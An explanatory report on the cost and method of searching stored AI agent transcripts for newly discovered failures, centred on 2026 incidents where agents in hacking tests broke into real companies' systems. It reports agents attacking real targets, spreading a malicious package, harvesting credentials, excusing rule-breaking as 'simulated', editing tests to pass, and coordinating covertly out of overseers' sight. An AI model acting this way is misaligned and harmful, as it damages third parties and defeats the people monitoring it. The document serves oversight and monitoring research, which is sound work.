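# The economics of searching past AI agent transcripts for newly discovered failures

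## What is a retrospective review of agent transcripts?

A retrospective review of agent transcripts is a search through stored records of AI agents' work for a kind of failure that nobody was looking for at the time. An AI agent is a language model that works through a task on its own over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line and choosing each step based on the result of the last. The companies that build the most capable models, here called laboratories, keep records of much of this work but read very few of them closely. A review begins when a new kind of misbehaviour is discovered, in a laboratory's own systems or a competitor's, and someone asks whether it has happened before.

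Old transcripts may show whether a newly discovered failure has happened before, and laboratories sometimes search them to find out. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, searched roughly 481 million transcripts in 2026 after learning that its agents had broken into real computer systems during tests. The cost of a search depends on the number of transcripts, how carefully the laboratory reads them and how many missed cases it will accept.

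### What a transcript holds

An agent run is one attempt by an agent at one task. The transcript is the stored record of that run, also called a log, a trace or a trajectory. *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, a post from the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests AI models, lists the usual contents: the task instructions, the agent's commentary, its tool calls and the tools' outputs. Many transcripts also include the reasoning the model writes before it acts.

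In an invented example, a shop's software calculates delivery charges, and one of its automated tests is failing. An agent has instructions to fix the program without changing the tests. It requests a list of files (a tool call) and receives their names (a tool result). It opens the code that calculates charges, writes a paragraph of reasoning about a rounding error, changes a line and runs the tests. One still fails. After two more attempts, the agent writes that the expected figure in the test "looks out of date", changes it from 4.99 to 5.00 and runs all the tests again. They pass, and the agent reports in its final message that it has fixed the bug.

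An automatic score based on those tests records the run as a success. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, distinguishes the transcript from the outcome, which is the state of the environment when the run ends. In the invented run, the outcome passes the tests, but the transcript contains the forbidden edit and the reasoning that led to it.

The transcript also contains the instruction that forbade the edit, which a search needs as much as the record of the agent's actions. Programmers often change tests for good reasons, so the actions alone would not settle whether the agent broke a rule. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) divide a run's record into inputs, execution and outputs, and argue that different questions need different parts of it. Classifying a cheat requires the full set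 of instructions as well as the agent's steps. They add that the instructions are often spread across several places (the task, the software wrapped around the model, the model provider's own settings), so it can be hard to work out afterwards exactly what the agent was shown. They think the written reasoning deserves special care because intent often appears there before any action reflects it.

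### Where transcripts come from

Training produces agent transcripts in bulk. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts practice tasks many times, and an automatic score rewards the better attempts. Each attempt is a run. Evaluations, the tests a laboratory or outside body uses to find out what a model can do, produce more transcripts. So do laboratory staff, who give agents coding and research work all day, and customers, who do the same through the laboratory's products, although some customers have agreements under which the laboratory keeps nothing. The corpus of a search is all the transcripts it could cover.

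Even one modest exercise can produce more text than a small team can read. The AI Security Institute tested agents based on nine models on 71 hacking puzzles, which produced 6,390 transcripts, many of them as long as a novel. Single runs are also getting longer, and some reach billions of tokens (words or pieces of words). *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) examines a smaller run, in which an agent tried to produce a machine-learning paper. That run generated about 13 million tokens, 89% of them from helper agents doing work the main agent had delegated. At three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, a person would need about 650 hours, or 16 working weeks, to read it all.

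Pilditch and colleagues write that reviewers' time cannot grow in proportion to the volume of transcripts and the pace of new models. Laboratories therefore have software do most of the reading, and people review what is left. At Anthropic, people review about 50 transcripts a week from the routine monitoring of internal use, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog's summary of a company document.

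### Live monitoring, routine checks and retrospective review

A live monitor checks an agent while it runs and can stop it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes one the company built that summer for its test environments. When a model aggressively probes the boundaries of its environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, the monitor blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. It has to act quickly because an alarm an hour later would not prevent the damage.

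Routine checks happen after the run, against a standing list of concerns, and often cover only part of the traffic. According to rud.is, software monitoring Anthropic's internal use reads all output containing reasoning from the most common agent set-ups, and a quarter of the more consequential tool calls from common coding agents. The rate is 0.2% for other internal traffic that involves tools and 0.02% for everything else. Evaluations had less protection than staff use. Anthropic says it watched some high-risk evaluations live, but generally ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards.

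People who supervise agents by hand make a similar distinction between watching an agent work and checking the result afterwards. The software developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) mostly didn't watch their agents work, because they gave them small, quick tasks and could inspect the finished code.

A retrospective review searches the transcripts of past agent runs for a failure pattern, which is a kind of unwanted behaviour or fault that someone can now describe well enough to search for. The runs finished before anyone was looking for that pattern. The event that prompts the review is called the trigger. Anthropic began what it called a "large-scale retrospective review" on 23 July 2026. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) identifies the trigger as OpenAI's disclosure two days earlier that several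 of its models had escaped from an isolated test.

The same software can serve all three activities. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) uses "scanner" for any automated method of finding patterns in logs, from a plain keyword match to a language model with written criteria, and notes that a scanner can work during a run or after it. A transcript classifier, the program that judges whether a transcript shows a given failure pattern, could be used for a routine check in March and a retrospective review in August. The August search is retrospective because it covers transcripts recorded before anyone was looking for that pattern.

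### Why the other checks do not make it unnecessary

People have to specify what a check looks for. Suppose that in the invented run a live monitor looked for attempts to reach the internet, and a routine check afterwards looked for deleted files and leaked passwords. Neither would flag the change from 4.99 to 5.00. Six months later the laboratory learns that its agents sometimes alter tests in order to pass them. It can add this pattern to both lists the same afternoon, but the live monitor covers only new runs and the routine check has already been run on the old ones, so somebody has to decide to check the old transcripts again. In August 2026 Anthropic deployed a new live monitor and separately ran automated monitors over transcripts from its recent internal evaluations.

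Kirgis and colleagues think that writing a longer list at the outset would not be enough, at least for evaluations, because even rigorous evaluators cannot foresee every shortcut an agent will find. For example, Anthropic's models did harm in a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its permitted scope. Anthropic later acknowledged that its pre-release tests had never included roughly that situation.

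Even a familiar behavior can take forms that nobody has described. Dubois and colleagues wanted to find runs in which an agent had refused a hacking task, and first searched for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". The search caught a few cases, but reading by hand turned up clear refusals in other words. They then used a language model with four defined categories. When they checked its answers, they noticed agents giving up early and claiming that the task was unsolvable. They broadened the definition of an indirect refusal to include these transcripts, which a check using the first definition would have missed.

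A more promising alternative is a broad monitor that looks for anything reckless or strange without relying on a list of known failures. Dubois and colleagues recommend a similar approach for exploration, such as giving a classifier an "other" category for cases that fit no existing description. This narrows the gap but doesn't close it, because the monitor still needs some criterion for what counts as reckless, and a persuasive transcript can mislead it. When Anthropic tried new monitors for sabotage and egregious recklessness on its known incidents, they missed the most worrying one, in which the model repeatedly reasoned that its surroundings were simulated.

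A failure can also go unsought for more mundane reasons. One is sampling, which at a rate of 0.2% leaves 499 of every 500 requests unread. A check may also be off without anyone noticing. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month period in which one setting disabled both the blocking of dangerous biology requests on certain platforms and the record of what the filter would have flagged. Dangerous biology was already a known concern, but nobody was looking for it on those platforms, and only the raw transcripts were left to search.

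### Measuring a search

Four quantities describe how well a search works. In the invented example below, a laboratory has 1,000 transcripts, and the agent altered its tests in 20 of them. The laboratory can search only 900 because the other 100 are in a forgotten archive.

| | True cases | Not cases | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Searched and flagged | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| Searched, not flagged | 4 | 866 | 870 |
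| Not searched | 4 | 96 | 100 |
| Whole corpus | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

- **Prevalence** is the share of all transcripts in the corpus that are true cases: 20 of 1,000, or 2%.
- **Coverage** is the share of the relevant transcripts that the search includes at all: 900 of 1,000, or 90%.
- **Recall** is the share of true cases among the searched transcripts that the search finds: 12 of 16, or 75%.
- **Precision** is the share of flagged transcripts that are true cases: 12 of 30, or 40%.

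The search has found 12 of the 20 cases, or 60%. Multiplying coverage by recall would suggest 67.5%. The actual figure is lower because the forgotten archive holds a disproportionately large share of the cases. This is a realistic concern, since records that a search misses may come from unusual set-ups that other controls also missed.

Precision falls when true cases are rare. The classifier in the table wrongly flags about 2% of the transcripts that don't contain the failure. In a million transcripts with only 100 true cases, it will find about 75 of them and raise some 20,000 false alarms. Somebody then has to separate the two, by hand or with a more expensive program. Kirgis and colleagues nonetheless advise evaluators looking for rare and dangerous acts to worry most about missed cases, on the grounds that false alarms can be caught by checking. For a million transcripts, that checking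 is itself a large expense.

After people have read the 30 flagged transcripts, a laboratory knows the top row of the table, but not how many transcripts in the other rows are true cases. Dubois and colleagues therefore insist that people also read a sample of the transcripts that the scanner did not flag. Without that step, the laboratory can't tell whether a low count of cases reflects good behaviour or a poor classifier.

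### Who pays and who benefits

When a laboratory runs a retrospective review, it pays for computing time to read the transcripts, engineers to assemble them, and people to check the results. It cannot know beforehand whether there is anything to find. Anthropic similarly observes that the costs of building tests for agents are visible upfront, while the benefits accumulate later. Kirgis and colleagues say that analyzing agents' records has not become standard practice because it is costly to do well and there is too little accountability for skipping it.

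Some of the benefit goes to the laboratory. It may discover that cheating inflated a test score, or that a training task rewards cheating. Anthropic thinks that training environments that can be solved by cheating, or only by cheating, contribute disproportionately to misaligned behaviour, so finding one early has real financial value. Outsiders benefit too. When Anthropic told the organisations whose systems its models had entered, neither of the two it could initially reach had noticed the intrusion. They learned of it from a search they had not paid for, and other laboratories learned what to look for in their own records.

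A laboratory that considers only its own benefit may decline a review that is worth doing for society as a whole. Let C be the cost of a review, p the chance that it finds something important, L the value of such a finding to the laboratory, and O its value to everyone else. The laboratory will go ahead when p × L is greater than C, but the review is worth doing for society when p × (L + O) is greater than C. With invented figures of $1 million for C, 5% for p, and $15 million each for L and O, the laboratory expects a benefit of $750,000 and declines, even though the expected benefit to all parties is $1.5 million.

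The chance p is the probability that the failure is somewhere in the corpus and that the search finds it. Reading fewer transcripts or using a cheaper classifier lowers C, but it usually lowers p too.

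## What did the large searches of 2026 find and miss?

Anthropic prioritized speed in its first search, in July 2026, which found three break-ins within about a day but missed a fourth that surfaced by chance in August. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, over 3,000 times as many as in the first search, and found nothing else as serious.

### From OpenAI's disclosure to the first report

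OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July triggered Anthropic's review. OpenAI's models had escaped their test environment through a zero-day, a previously unknown software flaw, and then broken into the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. The models were trying to cheat on a hacking test, according to Osmonbekov (2026), in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit …*.

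On Thursday 23 July, Anthropic began reviewing its own hacking tests to see whether Claude had also reached the internet from environments that were supposed to have no connection. That day it found transcripts in which this might have happened, and it stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations. By Friday it had identified three incidents. On Monday 27 July it notified Irregular, the outside company whose test environment was involved, and began contacting the three organisations whose systems Claude had entered. It was still trying to reach one of them when it published its report on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's disclosure.

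The search covered 141,006 evaluation runs in which Anthropic thought Claude could have obtained internet access. All three incidents came from capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve hidden information, the flag. The prompts told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew this until the review.

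In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 failed to break into its assigned target, came across a real company with almost the same name and attacked it instead. It got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry of Python software, and 15 real systems installed it. One was a security company's scanner, which leaked credentials that the model then used to enter the company's database. In a sixth run, an internal research model lost contact with its target, scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. These six runs were one in every 23,501 searched.

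The evidence could appear late in a transcript. In the Opus 4.7 run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model worked on its proper target until around action 1,816 of 2,074, when it found the real company. Someone who read only the first 85% of the transcript would have seen an ordinary exercise.

### The transcripts that the first search left out

In August Anthropic was assembling transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models and had been discussing an outside investigation with the company. While doing so, Anthropic found transcripts that the July search had missed, from runs in which the model also had internet access. It scanned them and found a fourth incident, from January 2026.

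Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, describes how an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target while working on a different challenge in the same Irregular environment. It had given the target an IP address that conflicted with another machine's. The model recognised that it could no longer solve the task and tried to quit, but the command failed because of a fault in Anthropic's test software. It tried to quit seven more times. It also looked for other machines and found one belonging to an outside party, using the same route to the internet as the research model had in its incident. It used a password in a file to get administrator access, then collected more credentials and read one person's personal information. The run ended only when the model used up its token budget.

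The July report had dated the earliest incidents to April. The January case happened three months earlier, and Anthropic found it about seven months afterward. The company's preliminary view is that it was no more severe than the other three.

To explain the miss, Anthropic said that its July scan "relied on an agentic search" because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose quickly. The term usually means that an AI agent decides which queries to run and which files to open, whereas an exhaustive scan applies the same check to every file. An agent can find promising material quickly, but it may leave no clear record of what it never opened. Anthropic has not said how many transcripts the search missed, where it had stored them or why the search missed them.

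The search probably missed the January transcript because the transcript was not included, rather than because it was misjudged. Part of the reason may be how Anthropic chose which runs to search. It included the 141,006 runs in which it believed Claude could have got online, but the incidents happened because people were wrong about which environments were online. A search that relies on the same sort of belief is liable to leave out the environments that staff have misunderstood.

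Searching for wording from the first three incidents might not have helped either. Mythos 5 and the research model repeatedly described the internet as a simulation, so "simulated" would have been an obvious search term, but the Opus 4.6 version never described it that way. In 87% of its reasoning passages, it referred to the systems it was attacking as part of the exercise, and in about 1% it raised the possibility that they belonged to someone outside the exercise.

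### The search of 481 million transcripts

After the fourth incident, Anthropic widened the search. The new corpus included every transcript from its Frontier Red Team, the group that probes its models for dangerous abilities, as well as training environments, logs of helper agents and many evaluations unrelated to hacking, among other material. A first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses. It flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9% of the total, which Claude then reviewed.

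This corrected the main weakness of the July search. Staff no longer had to know which environments were connected to the internet, because a run that had reached it would normally have left addresses in its transcript.

The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. Those four incidents involved seven runs, about one per 69 million transcripts.

| | July search | August scan of the missed set | Wider search |
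|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | 141,006 | Not published | About 481 million |
| Method | Agentic search | Not published | Check for signs of internet access, then review by Claude |
| New incidents | 3 (six runs) | 1 (one run) | None |
| Known incident runs per transcript searched | 1 in 23,501 | Not known | About 1 in 69 million |

The two rates in the bottom row differ by a factor of nearly 3,000, mainly because the July search concentrated on hacking tests, where a model is told to attack something. The wider search added a huge number of transcripts from work in which a break-in was much less likely. Both rates count only the cases that Anthropic found, so neither is a true prevalence.

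The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models that reached the open internet* credits the large search with discoveries that Anthropic had already made. The article calls the search a forensic exercise that almost no other developer could have run at that scale, and remarks that it still took until August to find a January incident. A shortage of reading capacity does not seem to have caused that delay, because Anthropic found the January case once it scanned the right set of transcripts, before the large search began. The large search added reassurance that there were no more cases like it.

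The search found all four known incidents, which is a good sign, but it is hard to say how reassuring. A search that catches only half of all such incidents would still catch all four one time in 16, if each were an independent draw. These four were not independent, because they all came from hacking exercises built by one company, and Anthropic knew about every one of them when it designed the search. The result is weaker evidence that the search would catch other kinds of misbehavior. If an agent broke into another of the laboratory's own systems and never contacted an outside address, the first stage could discard the transcript before Claude saw it.

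Coverage is uncertain too. Anthropic says it included "many" non-cyber evaluations, which is not all of them, and its list does not mention customers' use of its products. It gives no total for the transcripts it holds, so outsiders cannot calculate what share it searched.

Several other figures are missing from the main text of the assessment:

- the cost of the search, in money or computing time;
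- the length of the transcripts, apart from a few details about the incident runs, which took between 10 and 34 hours of active work;
- the number of transcripts that Claude flagged in the second stage, and how many of them people then read.

Anthropic doesn't report the lengths of the transcripts, so anyone estimating the cost has to guess at the amount of text. It also doesn't report how many transcripts Claude flagged, so nobody outside the company can calculate the precision of Claude's review. Anthropic doesn't say whether anyone read a sample of the roughly 472 million transcripts that the first stage discarded.

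The phrase "similar or worse severity" excludes less severe cases. Anthropic has not counted those either, though some probably exist. In a separate scan of recent internal evaluations, reported on 31 August, Anthropic found no model breaking through the boundary of its test environment to reach forbidden outside resources. It did find models exploiting various misconfigurations, but none of these cases compromised outside systems.

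### What a closer reading changed

Anthropic found the right transcripts but did not necessarily understand them. In July it judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a model alignment failure, largely because Claude had kept writing that its surroundings were simulated. In September it said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude wrote, and that its wish to disclose promptly had limited the first analysis.

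One experiment greatly weakened the July account. Researchers showed each tool result from the Mythos 5 run to a separate copy of the model, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of the results to be evidence of a real system. In the original run, the model had clearly said so in its reasoning for about 1% of its actions. Anthropic concluded that the model could recognise the evidence but was biased towards interpretations that let it carry on.

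A second finding from July also looked weaker on closer study. Anthropic had been somewhat reassured that the internal research model, the newest of the three, stopped attacking when it realised that its target was real. Researchers later reran the model from that point many times, and it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of the reruns. Each transcript records only one run, so even a search that finds every case can't show how the same model would usually behave in the same position.

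The closer reading also gave Anthropic a new failure pattern to search for, which it calls biased reasoning and had not tracked closely before the incidents. It used language models as classifiers to look for mild forms of the pattern in the records of past training. The classifiers flagged between 1.7% and 4.1% of training episodes, depending on the model and the stage of training. In these episodes the model recognised a rule, argued its way around it and then broke it. In the largest group, 42% of the flagged Mythos 5 episodes, the model reasoned in some form that the tests wouldn't check.

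A narrower search came closer to what had gone wrong in the incidents. It looked for reckless, dishonest or destructive acts that a model had excused on the grounds that its surroundings were simulated. About 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes (one in 4,000) contained such acts. These episodes were concentrated in tasks that involved operating software on a screen, some of which had flaws that made the intended solution impossible. The model guessed large numbers of passwords, made up data and reset other accounts' passwords. Because the surroundings really were simulated, the acts harmed nobody, and a search for real break-ins would not have counted them.

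Anthropic advises caution with absolute rates from a single classifier and has more confidence in comparisons. In one comparison, biased reasoning did not become more common as training went on, which suggests that the training tasks did not consistently reward it. Anthropic found no single root cause of the biased reasoning.

### How other organisations learned of their cases

Anthropic's review probably led to discoveries at other laboratories. Irregular did not know about the misconfiguration until the review, and Anthropic notified it on 27 July. Irregular later said it had notified all "relevant labs" in late July (Sabin, 2026, *Google's AI hacked three companies in testing*). Nobody has published the full sequence of messages, but the dates fit this explanation, and Irregular confirmed that the same security issues were behind the incidents at several laboratories.

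Google's three incidents happened in May. Its Gemini model was doing a capture-the-flag exercise in which the fictional company had the same name as a real one. In one case it guessed passwords until it got in, and in the other two it used credentials from a public repository. According to Sabin, it stopped as soon as it identified the systems as belonging to real companies. Google confirmed the incidents on 18 September, after the *Wall Street Journal* reported them. That was about seven weeks after Irregular's notifications and four months after the events. Google says it contacted the affected parties, but it is not known to have published any account of a search of its own transcripts.

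Meta's case became public sooner. On 5 August, CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing* carried the company's statement, which blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular. Meta has not explained how it found the incident. Given the dates, the most likely explanation is that Irregular notified it, but Meta could also have searched its own records after reading Anthropic's report. A spokesperson told Osmonbekov that the company was still investigating and would "issue a full retrospective". Meta does not appear to have published one by early December.

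OpenAI had a case at Irregular as well. Willison's (2026) blog entry *5th August 2026* quotes OpenAI's explanation that a fictional target's name coincided with a real domain and that the model exploited the real website. OpenAI also described runs by the AI Security Institute in which the agents had internet access but no explicit instructions on how they could use it. The institute found that GPT-5.6 Sol had taken two unsanctioned actions, one of which involved an access token that another laboratory's agent had left in public view. The institute reported a separate incident involving Claude Mythos 5 from its own tests on 4 August, which Anthropic's September assessment does not cover.

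Outsiders may also have found activity that OpenAI's disclosures left out. The Next Web reports that researchers identified at least ten undisclosed sites that the company's agents had used. Details of the Hugging Face incident also emerged in stages. On 5 August, two weeks after the first disclosure, OpenAI researchers said that before the breach, the models had been using an internal message board without the company's knowledge to help each other.

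METR also searched its own evaluations. In a post at the end of August about attacks on its computer systems, METR (2026) said that an initial scan had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. It did not say how many transcripts it had scanned or how, and it promised a more detailed update "soon". No such update seems to have appeared by early December. Much can go unnoticed in a busy evaluation programme. In the same post, METR said that a thief had used about $600,000 worth of its model credits over three weeks, and that the theft did not stand out because staff were so used to heavy usage and odd error messages.

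METR's investigation of the Anthropic incidents is a separate project. Under the agreement Anthropic announced in September, METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and talk to employees, who may share confidential information. The initial eight-week term, which can be extended, would have ended in early November if it began at the announcement. METR does not appear to have published its findings by early December.

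METR did publish a review of another Anthropic document in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's August report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication, but it made no redactions. A few days earlier, Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, had reported that METR was getting much broader access, but the three reviewers had started under the old terms.

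METR investigated the OpenAI case faster. Two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices and concentrated on events between 7 and 13 July. Their findings were public by the end of August, when beSpacific reposted *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They had a known incident and about a week of events to examine, whereas Anthropic's incidents stretch from January to the summer and involve four models.

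## What does it cost to read every transcript once?

Having a language model read all 481 million transcripts once would cost roughly $1.3 million with a small model or $100 million with one of the best, at late-2026 prices and with the usual discounts. This assumes an average length of 50,000 tokens, because Anthropic has not published the actual average. Anthropic had Claude read only the 2% of transcripts that a first check had flagged.

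### The cost formula

Companies that sell access to language models charge by the token. By the rule of thumb in Anthropic's *Pricing*, the company's price list, a token is about four characters or three-quarters of an English word. Text that the model reads (input) has one price, and text that it writes (output) has a higher one. OpenAI works out a customer's bill by multiplying the number of tokens of each kind by its rate and adding the results. For a search of stored transcripts, the same arithmetic gives:

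C = N × (T × a + U × b) + S + W

- **C** is the cost of the search.
- **N** is the number of transcripts.
- **T** is the average number of tokens the model reads per transcript, and **a** is the price of each.
- **U** is the average number of tokens it writes per transcript, and **b** is the price of each.
- **S** is the cost of setting up the search.
- **W** is the cost of the staff time spent checking what it flags.

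Suppose that the average transcript is 50,000 tokens long, or about 37,500 words, and that input costs $1 per million tokens. The 481 million transcripts then contain about 24 trillion tokens, and reading them once would cost about $24 million. An agent could reach 50,000 tokens just from opening 20 web pages, since Anthropic estimates that an average page is 2,500 tokens.

Output usually adds little to the cost. If the classifier writes 500 tokens about each transcript, enough for a verdict and a short explanation, it writes 1% as much as it reads. Output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens on the models priced below, so this adds 5% to the bill. If the model reasons at length before answering and writes 5,000 tokens per transcript, the output would cost half as much as the input.

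Set-up costs depend more on how untidy the records are than on how many there are. Engineers have to find the transcripts, convert them to a common format, write the classifier's instructions and try them on known cases. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) describes similar work on a project that ran agents through nine standard tests. Setting up one test could take one person a week before the team built shared software. Five engineers working for a month at an assumed $1,500 a day each would cost $150,000.

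Staff time depends on how many transcripts the classifier flags. If it flagged one in 10,000, people would have 48,100 to check. At ten minutes each and $100 an hour (also assumptions), checking them would take about 8,000 hours and cost $800,000. Ten minutes is enough to read the suspicious passage and its surroundings, whereas reading a whole 50,000-token transcript would take two and a half hours. People at Anthropic review about 50 transcripts a week from routine monitoring, and at that rate the checking would take more than 18 years.

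The formula leaves out storage, which a laboratory pays for whether or not it ever searches the records.

### Prices in late 2026

The cost of reading every transcript depends far more on the size of the model than on which company sells it. The November version of Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model that Anthropic recommends for tasks such as classification, at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic sells for the most demanding work, costs 80 times as much, at $8 and $40. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists the same prices as Fable for its top model, GPT-6.2 Astra, and in September OpenAI charged $0.10 and $0.50 for its small model, GPT-6 Luna.

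Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all charge half price for batch processing, in which the customer submits many requests together and waits for the answers. A second discount, prompt caching, applies to text that many requests share. The provider stores the processed text for a while, and each request that reuses it pays 10% of the normal input price for that text on Haiku 5.5 and 2.5% on Fable 5.2. In a search, the shared text is the classifier's instructions. The transcripts are all different, so caching doesn't lower the price of reading them.

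The table below assumes 50,000 tokens per transcript, 2,000 tokens of instructions and a 500-token answer. It covers computing only.

| | Claude Haiku 5.5 | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Reading the transcripts | $2.4 million | $192.4 million |
| Reading the instructions | $0.1 million | $7.7 million |
| Writing the answers | $0.1 million | $9.6 million |
| **Total at list price** | **$2.6 million** | **$209.7 million** |
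| Total with batch discount | $1.31 million | $104.9 million |
| Total with batch discount and cached instructions | $1.27 million | $101.1 million |

Batch processing halves the bill, and caching the instructions saves only another 3% or 4%. With the small model, the assumed costs of set-up and checking come to $950,000, three-quarters of the computing bill. With the large model, they would add less than 1%. These figures assume that the classifier flags one transcript in 10,000. If it flagged one in 1,000, checking alone would cost $8 million, about six times the small model's computing bill. A laboratory that uses the cheapest model therefore has to worry about false alarms at least as much as about tokens.

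Caching saves much more when a laboratory asks several questions about the same transcript. On Fable 5.2, storing a transcript for five minutes costs 1.25 times the normal input price, and each reuse costs 0.025 times that price. Asking five questions within that time would cost 1.35 times as much as one reading, rather than five times. But Anthropic's caches last for an hour at most and OpenAI's for 12 hours, so when someone discovers a new failure pattern the following year, the laboratory has to pay for the whole reading again.

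By then the reading will probably be cheaper. The $1 in the first example was the list price of Anthropic's small model, Haiku 4.5, in early October 2026. By mid-November its successor cost a tenth as much for prompts under 100,000 tokens. OpenAI's small models became cheaper too. GPT-5.6 Luna cost $0.20 per million input tokens from 30 July, according to OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6*, and two months later GPT-6 Luna cost half that. Prices of the best models have fallen more slowly. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports a cut from $10 to $8 between versions 5.1 and 5.2. A laboratory that delayed a small-model search from October to November could have saved 90%, but anyone its agents had harmed would have waited longer to find out.

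### How long transcripts are

The estimate depends on the assumed transcript length. The best published comparison comes from Kapoor and colleagues, who ran agents 21,730 times in 2025 on coding, science, web browsing and customer service tasks. The logs contain 2.5 billion tokens, or about 115,000 per run. At that average, the corpus of 481 million transcripts would hold 55 trillion tokens, and the first example would cost $55 million instead of $24 million. If the average were 10,000 tokens, it would cost less than $5 million.

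The figure of 115,000 may be too high for this purpose, because it counts the tokens in calls to the models. At each step, an agent typically sends the model everything that has happened so far, so the same web page or file can appear in dozens of calls, but it has to appear only once in a transcript.

The runs cost Kapoor and colleagues about $40,000, or $1.84 each. Reading all 2.5 billion tokens with Haiku 5.5 would cost $250 at list price if every prompt stayed under the threshold, and $1,250 if every prompt exceeded it. With Fable 5.2 it would cost $20,000. The comparison is a little unfair because the runs were at 2025 prices, but reading a transcript should generally cost less than making it with the same model. The agent's model had to read every tool result at least once and write all of its own reasoning at the higher output price, while a classifier reads everything once and writes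 only a short answer. A full reading with a model 80 times cheaper than the agent's should therefore add around 1% to the computing bill.

Kapoor and colleagues used a language model to help inspect the logs of four of the nine tests. They found agents looking up the answers online and, in a flight-booking task, charging the wrong credit card. They also discovered that one of their agent set-ups had been exposed to leaked test data, and they threw out its results after having paid for the runs.

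### Why long runs break the estimate

Multiplying the average transcript length by a fixed price can underestimate the cost on Haiku 5.5, because a prompt of more than 100,000 tokens costs five times as much per token, and the higher price applies to the whole prompt. Suppose that 95% of the transcripts are 10,000 tokens long and the other 5% are 810,000. The average is still 50,000, but reading them whole would cost $10.2 million at list price rather than $2.4 million, and nearly all of the money would go on the long ones. OpenAI's large models can have thresholds too. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, input costs twice as much when a prompt exceeds 272,000 tokens.

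Some transcripts are too long for a single prompt. Fable 5.2 can read a million tokens at once and GPT-6 Astra slightly more, but the paper-writing run that Pilditch and colleagues examined came to about 13 million. A laboratory has to split such a transcript and have the model read the pieces separately.

Splitting adds relatively few tokens. If each 100,000-token prompt contains 90,000 tokens of transcript and 10,000 tokens of background, the 13-million-token run becomes 145 prompts. The background adds 11%, and the whole reading costs about $1.45 with Haiku 5.5. Each prompt needs the background because a rule and the act that breaks it may be far apart in the transcript. In the Claude Opus 4.7 run that attacked a real company, the attack came long after the instructions that defined the target. The last piece alone would look like a hacking exercise in progress. The classifier would also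 need the original instructions and a summary of the earlier pieces, and it could not recover any important detail that the summary left out. So the main drawback of splitting is probably missed cases rather than the added expense.

An agent could instead search the transcript and reread passages, but its growing context then becomes the main expense. If it reads a 500,000-token transcript in 50 steps of 10,000 tokens, and each step sends the model everything read so far, the model processes 12.75 million tokens, more than 25 times the transcript's length. This costs $102 at Fable 5.2's normal input price, compared with $4 for reading the transcript in one go. Caching lowers the cost to about $7.50, because at each step the model has already processed all but the newest 10,000 tokens.

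Even the number of transcripts can be ambiguous. Helper agents wrote most of the 13-million-token run, and a laboratory might store each helper's log as a separate transcript, which would raise the transcript count and lower the average length. The total number of tokens would stay the same, but anyone who wanted to judge the whole run would have to recombine the logs. Anthropic's corpus included logs of helper agents, and the company has not explained how it counted them.

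### What a laboratory pays for its own computing

A laboratory that reads transcripts with its own model pays for electricity, equipment and data centre staff rather than the list price, which includes a profit margin. It also gives up the chance to use the chips for other work in that time, such as serving customers or training the next model.

Suppose a model sells for $8 per million tokens and costs the laboratory $2 to run. If the chips would otherwise be idle, reading a million tokens costs $2. If the laboratory has to turn away paying customers to free the chips, it also loses $6 of profit, so the cost is $8, the same as the list price. Reading 24 trillion tokens would cost $48 million in the first case and $192 million in the second. The cost could exceed the list price if the search delayed a training run that the laboratory valued more than sales.

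OpenAI's prices depend heavily on how soon the customer needs the result. For GPT-6.2 Astra, eligible background requests cost 30% less than normal if the customer can wait two hours, and 40% less for eight hours. The fastest service costs three times the normal price until the end of February 2027. A million input tokens can therefore cost $4.80 or $24. Part of that gap may reflect how much impatient customers will pay, but it also suggests that computing time is worth much less in quiet periods than in busy ones. A retrospective review can usually wait for a quiet period, though Anthropic's first search was too urgent to wait.

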